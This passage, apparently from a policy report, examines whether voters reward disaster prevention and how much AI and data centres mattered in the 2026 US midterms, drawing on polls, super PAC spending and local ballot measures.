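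Bartels and Christopher Achen have also argued that voters punish incumbents for events that no government controls. Their most famous example is from July 1916, when sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore. Tourists stayed away, and some resorts had three-quarters of their rooms empty in high season. Residents demanded federal help, although the government could do little about sharks. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about 3 percentage points of the vote in the four beach counties when he stood for re-election that November, compared with the rest of the state and allowing for his 1912 result.

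Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, disputed this. They collected data on every fatal shark attack in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. Their estimates for New Jersey in 1916 became smaller and less certain when they changed which counties or control variables they used. They also repeated the coastal comparison in states and years without shark attacks and found statistically significant differences in 27% of cases, when chance alone should produce about 5%. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports their conclusion that a gap like New Jersey's would appear about 32% of the time even if sharks had no effect. Achen and Bartels had put the figure at about 1%.

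Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks neither ruin a local economy nor lead anyone to blame the president, so they never expected those attacks to change votes. They defended their choice of counties on historical grounds. They had left out Essex County, for example, because its Democratic boss was Wilson's enemy and had worked against him in 1912, which makes that year a bad baseline for the county. Including Essex makes the estimated loss slightly larger but less precise. They said the comparisons without sharks involved coastal and inland counties, which often vote differently for familiar political reasons.

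On balance, this last answer supports Fowler and Hall, because if coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones, a swing in four of them in 1916 is weak evidence that shark attacks changed votes. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) takes up the case again. But Achen and Bartels don't rely on it alone. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters "punish most of the time", though the effect varied a great deal.

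Incumbents could reliably lose votes after disasters even if voters are rational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that disasters change what voters can learn about those in office. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of mayors have prepared well for floods, that a challenger has a 50% chance of doing so, and that voters care about nothing else. In a year without floods, voters learn nothing new, so they keep every mayor, because 60% is better than 50%. In a year with floods, they see which towns were ready and remove the 40% of mayors who had not prepared well, without blaming any mayor for the flood itself.

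Voters like these would sanction neglect and select better officials, the two functions of elections that Fearon distinguished. They would also reward preparation, but only after a disaster had tested it. Healy and Malhotra's model allows a rough check because it included preparedness spending from the previous election cycle and its interaction with later damage. The president's party did no better in counties that had received such money and then suffered a disaster. The check is weak, since a president of the other party may have been in office when the money was spent, but it gives no sign that voters give credit for past preparation.

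### Pandemics

Pandemics resemble some of the feared AI harms more closely than floods do, because they can spread across a whole country and governments can prepare for them years ahead. But they are harder to study. Researchers can compare counties that have levees with counties that don't, but a national stock of vaccines covers everyone, which leaves few unprepared places to compare.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, yet Achen and Bartels found no sign that voters punished those in office for it. They argue that suffering rarely affects an election unless politicians or organised groups turn it into a political problem. If they are right, the number of deaths matters less than whether someone persuades voters that the government should have acted.

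Voters may even support incumbents more while the danger is still growing. Researchers who studied French voters at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic argue that fear makes people more likely to support those in power, especially when nobody yet knows the best response. An incumbent who had not prepared could benefit as much as one who had prepared well, at least if the election came early in the crisis.

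In a 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, most people, including most Trump voters and most of those who distrust government, said the government should have spent more before Covid to prepare for such a pandemic. But voters could believe this without knowing whom to vote against, because presidents and Congresses of both parties had set the earlier budgets. By 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on the survey's 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief spending, although most people still put prevention first. These findings don't show whether voters would reward a government that prepared well for a pandemic.

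### From floods to AI

Healy and Malhotra used more than 15,000 county election results, and damaging weather had struck nearly all of these counties in the three years before the vote. Researchers have no such series of AI disasters. A federal law on frontier AI would also apply to every county at once, so a model like theirs could not separate any effect on the president's vote from other national changes that year. State laws would make some comparison possible, but a strict law in one state may also protect people in other states, where voters would have no reason to thank the legislators who passed it.

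The lack of past AI disasters also leaves legislators without a figure like the $15 saved for each dollar spent on flood preparedness. There has been too little damage for anyone to calculate the savings from inspecting AI companies by comparing losses with and without inspections. Gilens and colleagues found that people like prevention even without knowing such figures, but the researchers mostly asked about disasters in general and note that support for particular measures varies widely. Most people also know what a flood looks like, but they may not agree on what an AI disaster would be or whether a proposed rule would stop it.

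Voters would also find it harder to place blame. After an accident, they might blame the company that trained the model, the business that used it, the agency that failed to inspect it or a foreign state where the developer was based. An incumbent could point to any of these. If Achen and Bartels are right about the need for explicit blame, legislators who had ignored a warning could escape punishment by voters.

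If voters turned against everyone in office after a serious AI accident, they would be unfair to individual politicians, but they might make AI safer. Incumbents would have a reason to prevent accidents even where the law made someone else responsible. Relief payments could weaken that reason by winning the votes back. If an AI failure cut off electricity or emptied bank accounts, the government could pay the victims, much as it pays farmers after a drought.

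A small AI accident could make people pay attention before a larger one, though perhaps only briefly. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that support for the Green Party rose across Germany after the 2021 floods. Within weeks it returned to its earlier level, while incumbents who promised money for reconstruction gained votes. Legislators who needed public pressure to pass an AI law might have only weeks to use it, which may be too short unless they had already written the bill.

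## Opinion surveys on how much AI matters to voters

Politicians rely heavily on opinion polls to gauge public pressure. The results differ greatly depending on whether pollsters ask what people want done about AI or whether it affects their vote. Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, but only a few per cent call it their most important issue. After the November 2026 midterms, pollsters disagreed about whether AI had influenced many votes, mostly because they had asked different questions.

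### What people want

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), their report on the survey, reports that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is better than most because it includes a downside to the rules, though few respondents would notice a delay in AI development.

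People were still uneasy a year later, in July 2026, when 63% of likely voters described themselves as concerned about AI and 14% as excited, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

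Voters also seem to prefer laws to company promises. In Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), 86% support laws that would make AI data centres pay for their own additions to the electricity grid. Only 25% are confident that companies will keep the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a set of promises about similar costs.

The British public holds similar views. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey about two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm. The answers don't show whether any respondents would change their vote over AI regulation.

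American voters would have trouble using their vote to influence AI policy even if they wanted to. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked 3,554 adults for the Pew Research Center which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 22% agreed with the Democrats, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. The subject with the next highest share agreeing with neither party was the budget deficit, at 33%. Someone who wants strict rules for frontier AI but sees no difference between the parties will reasonably vote on another issue.

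### Where AI ranks

Pew also asked the registered voters in its July 2026 sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. The economy came first with 29%, including 15 points for the cost of living. Government ethics and reform got 9%, immigration 7% and healthcare 5%. AI is not on Pew's published list, which stops at 4%. An open question is a hard test because people have to think of AI unprompted, but it is a fair measure of what is on their minds.

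The share of voters choosing AI is little higher when the pollster offers it as an answer. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) polled 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts in May, and 1% chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority. Housing also got 1%, although housing costs worry many people, so a low rank on this kind of question doesn't mean voters are indifferent.

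The number rises when voters can give more than one answer. In Wisconsin, 10% put data centres among their top two issues in a Marquette poll cited by Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. But when 3,000 midterm voters could each pick five issues in *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), AI was not among the six chosen most often. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60%, and immigration came sixth with 30%.

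Congressional staff also think AI matters little to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to Americans deciding how to vote in the midterms. 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. The survey measures beliefs about voters, but those beliefs affect what a legislator works on, because a staff member who thinks AI wins no votes has little reason to put an AI bill ahead of one on grocery prices.

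### The dispute over the November 2026 vote

Three days after the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres had been a major factor for over half of voters. The following week Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists several other post-election figures, which seemed to fall in between. NBC News reported that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while the Associated Press reported that about one in four called AI data centres crucial. The CBS, NBC and AP figures may not be separate measurements, because according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*, all three organisations, along with ABC, CNN and Fox, used the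 same survey in 2026, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS.

NBC's 56% combines the 23% who said "crucial" with the 33% who said "major". The AP's "one in four" is therefore probably the same 23%, without the people who said "major". Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap with Cygnal, because the shared survey was very large. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows about 79,500 respondents for most national questions and about 39,000 for those asked of only half the sample.

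The gap comes mainly from the difference between rating issues and choosing among them. The shared survey let voters rate each issue separately. In NBC's figures, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. These add up to 382%, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues highly. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" implies that Cygnal's voters chose from a list instead.

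Two polls can give very different results about how much an issue matters to voters, and both can be correct, if they ask different questions. Suppose that 100 voters all care most about prices, then about corruption, then about data centres. All 100 may call data centres a major factor when asked to rate each issue, but none will mention them when asked for their main reason.

The shared survey gave a similar result when respondents had to choose one issue. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

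The table sets out how each pollster asked the question.

| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2026 | 2,779 registered voters | "What one issue would you most like to hear the candidates" discuss; no list | Below 4% |
| Navigator, May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority"; one choice | 1% |
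| Cygnal, August 2026 | 1,500 likely voters | What "should be the top priority for U.S. Congress"; one choice | Not on the list |
| Punchbowl, before the midterms | Senior congressional staff | Issues "MOST important to Americans as they consider who to vote for"; three choices | 6% |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Voters nationally | Most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centres) |
| TrueDot, October 2026 | 1,952 registered voters | Most important issue in their vote; 15 issues | 3% (data centres) |
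| Shared Voter Poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How big a factor each issue was in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | What drove their vote | 1% |

The answers a survey offers affect its results as much as the question does. Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) listed eleven priorities in August, from inflation to abortion, and AI was not one of them. Yet when Cygnal asked the same voters directly about data centres, 44% expected new ones to harm the country and 19% expected them to help. Navigator did not offer AI as an answer before May 2026, so its earlier surveys can't show whether AI was becoming more important to voters.

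People choosing from a list of issues must also decide which one their worry belongs under. A voter who expects a data centre to raise their electricity bill could reasonably choose either "data centres" or "cost of living", and a pollster who offers both will probably count that voter under cost of living.

### Asking the same question two ways

The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which Lundry describes. On 29 October 2026, TrueDot randomly split its respondents into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote.

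Because TrueDot assigned people at random, the 24-point difference almost certainly comes from the wording. Asking "how much" implies there was some influence, and many people politely agree. But 33% could also be too low, since some people answer "no" to a screening question expecting it to shorten the survey. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, which is a reason to be careful with the 33% but doesn't explain a difference between two random halves of one sample.

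The shared exit poll's question resembles TrueDot's first version because it asked how big a factor data centres were. If the same effect occurred, giving voters a chance to say no first would have brought the share who said data centres influenced them at all well below 56%. Subtracting 24 points from NBC's figure would be wrong, though, because the two surveys used different samples and offered different answers.

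Survey results also depend on how the pollster describes a data centre. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described one as a building whose computers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI. In that survey, 49% favoured having one in their community and 40% opposed it. In November, the exit poll found 76% opposed to one in theirs. Opinion had moved during those six months, so wording explains only part of the difference.

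### Did data centres change the result?

Christian Britschgi argued in the magazine Reason that the midterms had been "the data center election after all". He pointed to the exit poll and to the local votes, nearly all of which went against data centres. He also argued that 3% naming data centres as their top issue was a sign of strength, because nobody would have named them in 2024, and that anger about data centres added to a wider anger about prices. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) takes a similar view.

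Lundry disagrees and calls it an election about affordability, in which data centres were the part that voters could see and vote against. Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately, while a vote for Congress combined them with every other issue.

The exit poll supports Lundry on this point. It found that 62% of Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate campaign, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Many people in those groups would have opposed both data centres and the Republican incumbent anyway.

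A poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, has the same problem. Voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points by Election Day, when neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The issue may have brought voters to the Democrats, or people who had decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have come to trust the party on data centres too. Climate Power chose which results to release.

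Britschgi mentions one piece of evidence against his view. Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, so that the ads no longer set the candidates apart. That is plausible, but candidates may also have run such ads mainly in difficult races, which would make the ads look less effective than they were.

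Data centres probably changed some votes in 2026, but far fewer than 56%. These surveys cannot show how many, because they did not measure how the same people would have voted if data centres had not been an issue.

### Electricity bills, jobs and loss of control

Nearly all of the 2026 figures are about data centres. A legislature that wanted to set conditions on training a frontier model would also need to know whether voters care about the models themselves.

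When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI itself (15%), strain on the electricity grid (15%) and water use (13%). Other surveys also found mostly local and practical concerns. In a University of Houston poll cited by Lundry, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data centre nearby to raise their bill. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes spring polling which suggested that many Americans cared more about what a data centre would do to life in their community than about bills. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

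"Harms from AI" could include lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children, surveillance, and people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Loss of control was the main worry about data centres for at most 15% of TrueDot's respondents, and probably for far fewer. More people may worry about losing control of AI in general, since someone can have that fear without connecting it to data centres.

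Jobs are a much more common worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it needs. Candidates' advisers also heard worries about jobs in 2026. At the webinar that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, described young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun.

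The closest figure on loss of control comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), its survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, found that 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This shows that most people will agree with a strict policy when someone presents it to them, but not that they think about the danger, let alone that they would vote on it.

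The categories may also overlap. In Mamo's view, the voters he met felt that the world was changing too fast and that they had less and less say in it, and their anger was not about any single use of AI. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same webinar that wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used to watch the public.

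If Persily is right, some people oppose data centres because they oppose AI, and data centres are the only part of it that most people can see. A legislator could then use that anger to build support for rules on frontier AI. But a law that made data centres pay for their own electricity would satisfy voters worried about their bills without changing how models are trained or used internally. Legislators who want credit from voters have good reason to pass that law first.

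### Experiments with candidates

A *conjoint experiment* can test more directly whether a candidate's position on AI wins votes. Researchers show survey respondents pairs of invented candidates, with each candidate's party, experience and policies set at random, and ask them to choose one. If candidates who promise to inspect AI companies win 53% of their match-ups and otherwise identical candidates win 48%, the promise adds about 5 points. The method doesn't rely on respondents to explain their own choices, which people often do badly.

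Most of the 2026 polls did not go this far. TrueDot randomly varied the question, but not the candidates. Napolitan asked voters to choose between a candidate who wanted to ban new data centres because of their energy and water use and one who wanted to build them for the jobs and tax revenue. That is closer to an election than a question about priorities is, but the candidates differed only on data centres. A real voter who dislikes data centres may still prefer the party of the candidate who supports them, or trust that candidate more on healthcare.

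Even a well-designed experiment would probably overstate the effect of an AI promise, because respondents are told about the promise and few real voters would know about it. Disaster prevention did better in the surveys by Gilens and colleagues than in real elections for the same reason. An experiment can still show how much a position would help a candidate if every voter heard about it, which can help a campaign decide whether to advertise it.

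### Small groups of voters and close elections

An issue that matters most to 3% of voters can decide an election. If half of those voters already support the candidate they prefer on AI, and the other half switch to that candidate because of it, the candidate gains 1.5 points and the opponent loses 1.5, which changes the margin by 3 points. On the morning after the 2026 election, only dozens of votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race. But the 3% would have to agree on what they want, and they may not, since some people who call AI their top issue want it built faster.

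National polls are poorly suited to finding such groups. In a sample of 1,000, 3% is 30 people, too few to show reliably whether they lean towards one side or would really switch. Polls also don't measure other ways a small group can influence a legislator, such as donating, volunteering or turning up at meetings.

### How quickly salience can change

Data centres became a national issue in less than a year. In December 2025, only 43% of Americans had heard at least something about them, according to Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers*. By August 2026, 67% of likely voters told Cygnal that they had heard at least a good amount about data centre construction, up 17 points since May. Emerson found that opposition rose from 42% in December to 63% in July. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose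 from 55% in October 2025 to 76% within a year. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a shift in public opinion from cautious optimism to outright opposition.

Concern about data centers grew gradually, without a disaster. Companies proposed building them near people's homes while electricity bills were rising, and candidates and local campaigners connected the two. Training a frontier model gives voters nothing comparable to see, so concern about it is unlikely to grow in the same way, though an accident could suddenly make it visible.

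Polls taken before a serious AI accident can't show how much more voters would care about AI after one. Pollsters can ask people how they would vote, but people predict their own reactions poorly, and those reactions would depend on who was hurt and whom journalists blamed. The increase in concern might also be brief, as it was for flood defences in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, especially if the accident harmed people far away.

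Pollsters could measure a jump in concern about AI after an accident if they had been asking the same question all along. They would need to keep AI on the list of answers even while only 1% of respondents choose it, and list the safety of AI systems separately from data centres. Otherwise, a legislator reading the polls after an accident might see that many voters cared about AI but not know whether they wanted inspections of AI companies or cheaper electricity.

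## The 2026 US elections: candidates, money and ballot measures

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that companies usually get the rules they want when few voters are watching, and often lose when many are. The evidence came mostly from rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers and very little to most voters. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how politicians hand such "quiet" issues to committees of experts, many of whom work for companies or owe their committee seats to them. Once voters start to care about an issue, politicians listen to them more.

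If Culpepper is right, the AI industry should have lost the arguments that voters followed in 2026, which were mostly about data centres, even where it spent heavily. It should have kept its influence over matters that few voters followed, such as how companies test models. An industry that understood this would also try to keep AI out of the campaign. The elections of 3 November 2026 were a fair test of how the industry does on issues that voters follow, but they hardly tested its influence on other issues, because almost nobody asked voters about model testing.

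### Two networks of donors

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs belonged mainly to two networks, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave large sums. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

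Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) says Leading the Future likewise aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

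AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. That is a lot for one industry but not for a national election. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, contributed more than $400 million, mostly outside the AI super PAC networks.

The two networks' television and online ads largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. A super PAC can attack a candidate over, say, immigration because of that candidate's AI bill. Voters who see the ad learn nothing about the bill, but the candidate and every other legislator know who paid and why. This is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts, because the donors fought over AI rules in a very public campaign without raising those rules with voters.

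Candidates had no such reason to avoid the subject. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, found ads about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) says that, by some estimates, up to $60 million was spent on these ads, and that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gives a much larger figure for ads about data centres. Some ads were about the super PACs themselves, including one in North Carolina's 1st District that attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having their support.

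### The primary in New York's 12th District

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million in support, according to Stan, whose figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

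Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so the industry group's spending can explain his loss only if attacks work much better than praise. The contest also had other candidates and other issues, and Bores might have come second even if neither network had spent anything.

The result also did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, since the winner wanted AI safeguards too. Voters in the district could not use this primary to choose between strict and light rules for AI, because both leading candidates supported safeguards.

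The primary may have had more effect on legislators in other states. Anyone thinking of sponsoring a similar law now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. They also know that a rival network might spend more in their defence, which makes the threat weaker than the one Fairshake posed in 2024. But that network's donors come from the same industry and could withdraw their support, and a legislator who depends on one AI company's allies for protection against another's is poorly placed to regulate either company.

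### The general election

Leading the Future was more cautious after June. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

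The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and portraying her as more interested in the president's data centre plans than in living costs. Andrews won. The super PACs' spending may have helped her by making the nickname more credible, though Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Texas and Iowa that night.

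White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, looked at the combined record of AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which had spent $250 million. The candidates they backed won all the safe races, but in competitive races most of the money went to candidates who lost. The victories in safe seats are no evidence that the super PACs can persuade voters, though that may not have been the purpose of the spending there. Members with safe seats tend to stay in Congress for a long time, and some may remember who helped them. If so, donors will learn whether the money was well spent from how Congress votes on AI bills, not from election results.

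Some candidates campaigned directly on regulating AI. The most ambitious was Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan and whose platform included a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He called AI the most important issue of the election, and won. His win is the best example from 2026 of a candidate gaining a seat in Congress after calling for controls on frontier AI before it causes harm. It doesn't show that Michigan voted for a ban on superintelligence, because El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, which worried far more people.

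In Colorado's 8th District, the Democrat Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, won the seat of the Republican Gabe Evans. The race was close, and voters at least did not reject Rutinel for his bill. Curi also listed Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, who ran in the 11th District, which includes most of San Francisco. Republicans have no realistic chance there, so the contest is little evidence of whether AI laws win over undecided voters.

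Data centres featured more often than AI laws in races for state office. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on new data centres until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

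Georgia also elects the commission that regulates its electricity companies, and the effect of data centres on bills had become a major issue in those elections. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that they gained a third in 2026, taking control of the commission for the first time since 1996. A commissioner deals with far fewer subjects than a governor, so this result is better evidence of voters' views on electricity and data centres than the race for governor.

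### Votes on data centres alone

The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures, where voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes, and nine other states held the rest. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban on data centres into the city charter. In Ohio, ten cities and villages passed charter amendments backed by Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to restrict large data centres, and several of the amendments won more than 70% of the vote.

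Counts of the measures vary. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) lists 47, and Ruddock mentions thirteen states instead of ten. The compilers probably disagree about what qualifies. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes bans, limits on the electricity a site may use, zoning decisions, agreements with developers and advisory questions. A "yes" vote restricted data centres on some ballots and allowed them on others. Voters opposed data centres either way, so a general habit of voting "no" can't explain the results.

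These votes isolate the issue, as Besley and Coate's unbundling is meant to do, because a resident of Ohio could vote against a data centre and still vote for a Republican senator. They show what people wanted on that issue, but not how much they cared about it.

Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, about 5,700 per measure, with results for some measures still incomplete. Of those votes, 77% favoured restriction. The places that voted were not typical, because a data centre usually got onto the ballot after a developer had proposed one and residents had organised against it. Even so, the result is very close to the national exit poll, in which 76% of midterm voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. The places that voted may therefore have been more organised than the rest of the country, but not much more opposed to data centres.

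Voters in Piqua, Ohio, went further and voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's planned $1 billion data centre there. Recalls let voters punish officials without waiting for the next election, which partly solves the timing problem in the formal models. But these officials had made a visible decision about a particular site. Residents could not have recalled anyone over how Meta trains its models, because no official in Piqua decides that.

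### The exception in Harwood

The only measure that went the other way was in Harwood, a small North Dakota town, where residents voted 325 to 105 against tighter reviews of large industrial projects. According to Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, the measure would have required an independent professional to review a large project's technical information before the city could approve it. The city would also have had to publish more information, hold at least one public hearing and give written reasons based on substantial evidence.

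The headline is a little misleading because the measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building on land the city had rezoned in 2025. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure but denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. Residents who had proposed the measure said a campaign against it had played a major role in the vote, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

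Of the measures described in detail, Harwood's most resembles the control in advance that some people want for frontier AI. It would have required independent experts, disclosure and a decision with reasons, and it lost by three to one. One vote by 430 people can't show that Americans dislike reviews, but it suggests that a review is harder to win support for than a ban. A ban is easy to explain to someone who dislikes data centres, whereas a review doesn't guarantee the result that person wants, and opponents can describe it as red tape for every other business in town.

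### What a city can control

Cities can refuse land for a data centre, and state regulators can make its electricity harder to get or more expensive. Neither power lets voters decide what a model may do, how a company must test it or whether staff may use it before release. Blocking a data centre also does not prevent a company from training a model, since it can use computers elsewhere.

If enough places refuse, though, companies will have fewer computers to train models on. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Restrictions in those states could slow the whole industry. That would be a crude form of before-the-fact control, because it would delay medical research along with dangerous experiments and would affect careful and careless companies alike. Nexus Hubbard, one of the largest sites under construction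 in Texas at 6,400 megawatts, will mostly serve Anthropic, which backs the network that wants stronger safeguards.

The other 55% of planned capacity is in states that seem less likely to act, and developers can change their plans. Companies short of computing power might also put their own research ahead of public products. A campaign against data centres would then reduce the computing power for uses that outsiders can see by more than it reduced the computing power for internal use.

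### Whether AI changed who won

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. But Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory. Prices were high, the war in Iran had affected the cost of petrol, and the party that doesn't hold the presidency usually gains seats in midterms. Garofalo thinks these reasons don't account for the scale of the victory. Opposition to data centres may help explain it, but so may other factors.

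Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a "booster". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. Whether this is evidence that boosters were more likely to lose depends on how many of the other House Republicans were boosters. If half of all House Republicans were, the chance of 13 or more boosters among 15 picked at random would be about 0.4%. If 85% were, the expected number would be almost 13, and the result would not be evidence that AI mattered. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans were boosters.

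In Newsweek's ratings, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voters could therefore get a different policy on data centres by changing the party in power, but not on AI safety measures such as inspections of AI companies. This fits with Pew's finding that about half of Americans agreed with neither party on AI.

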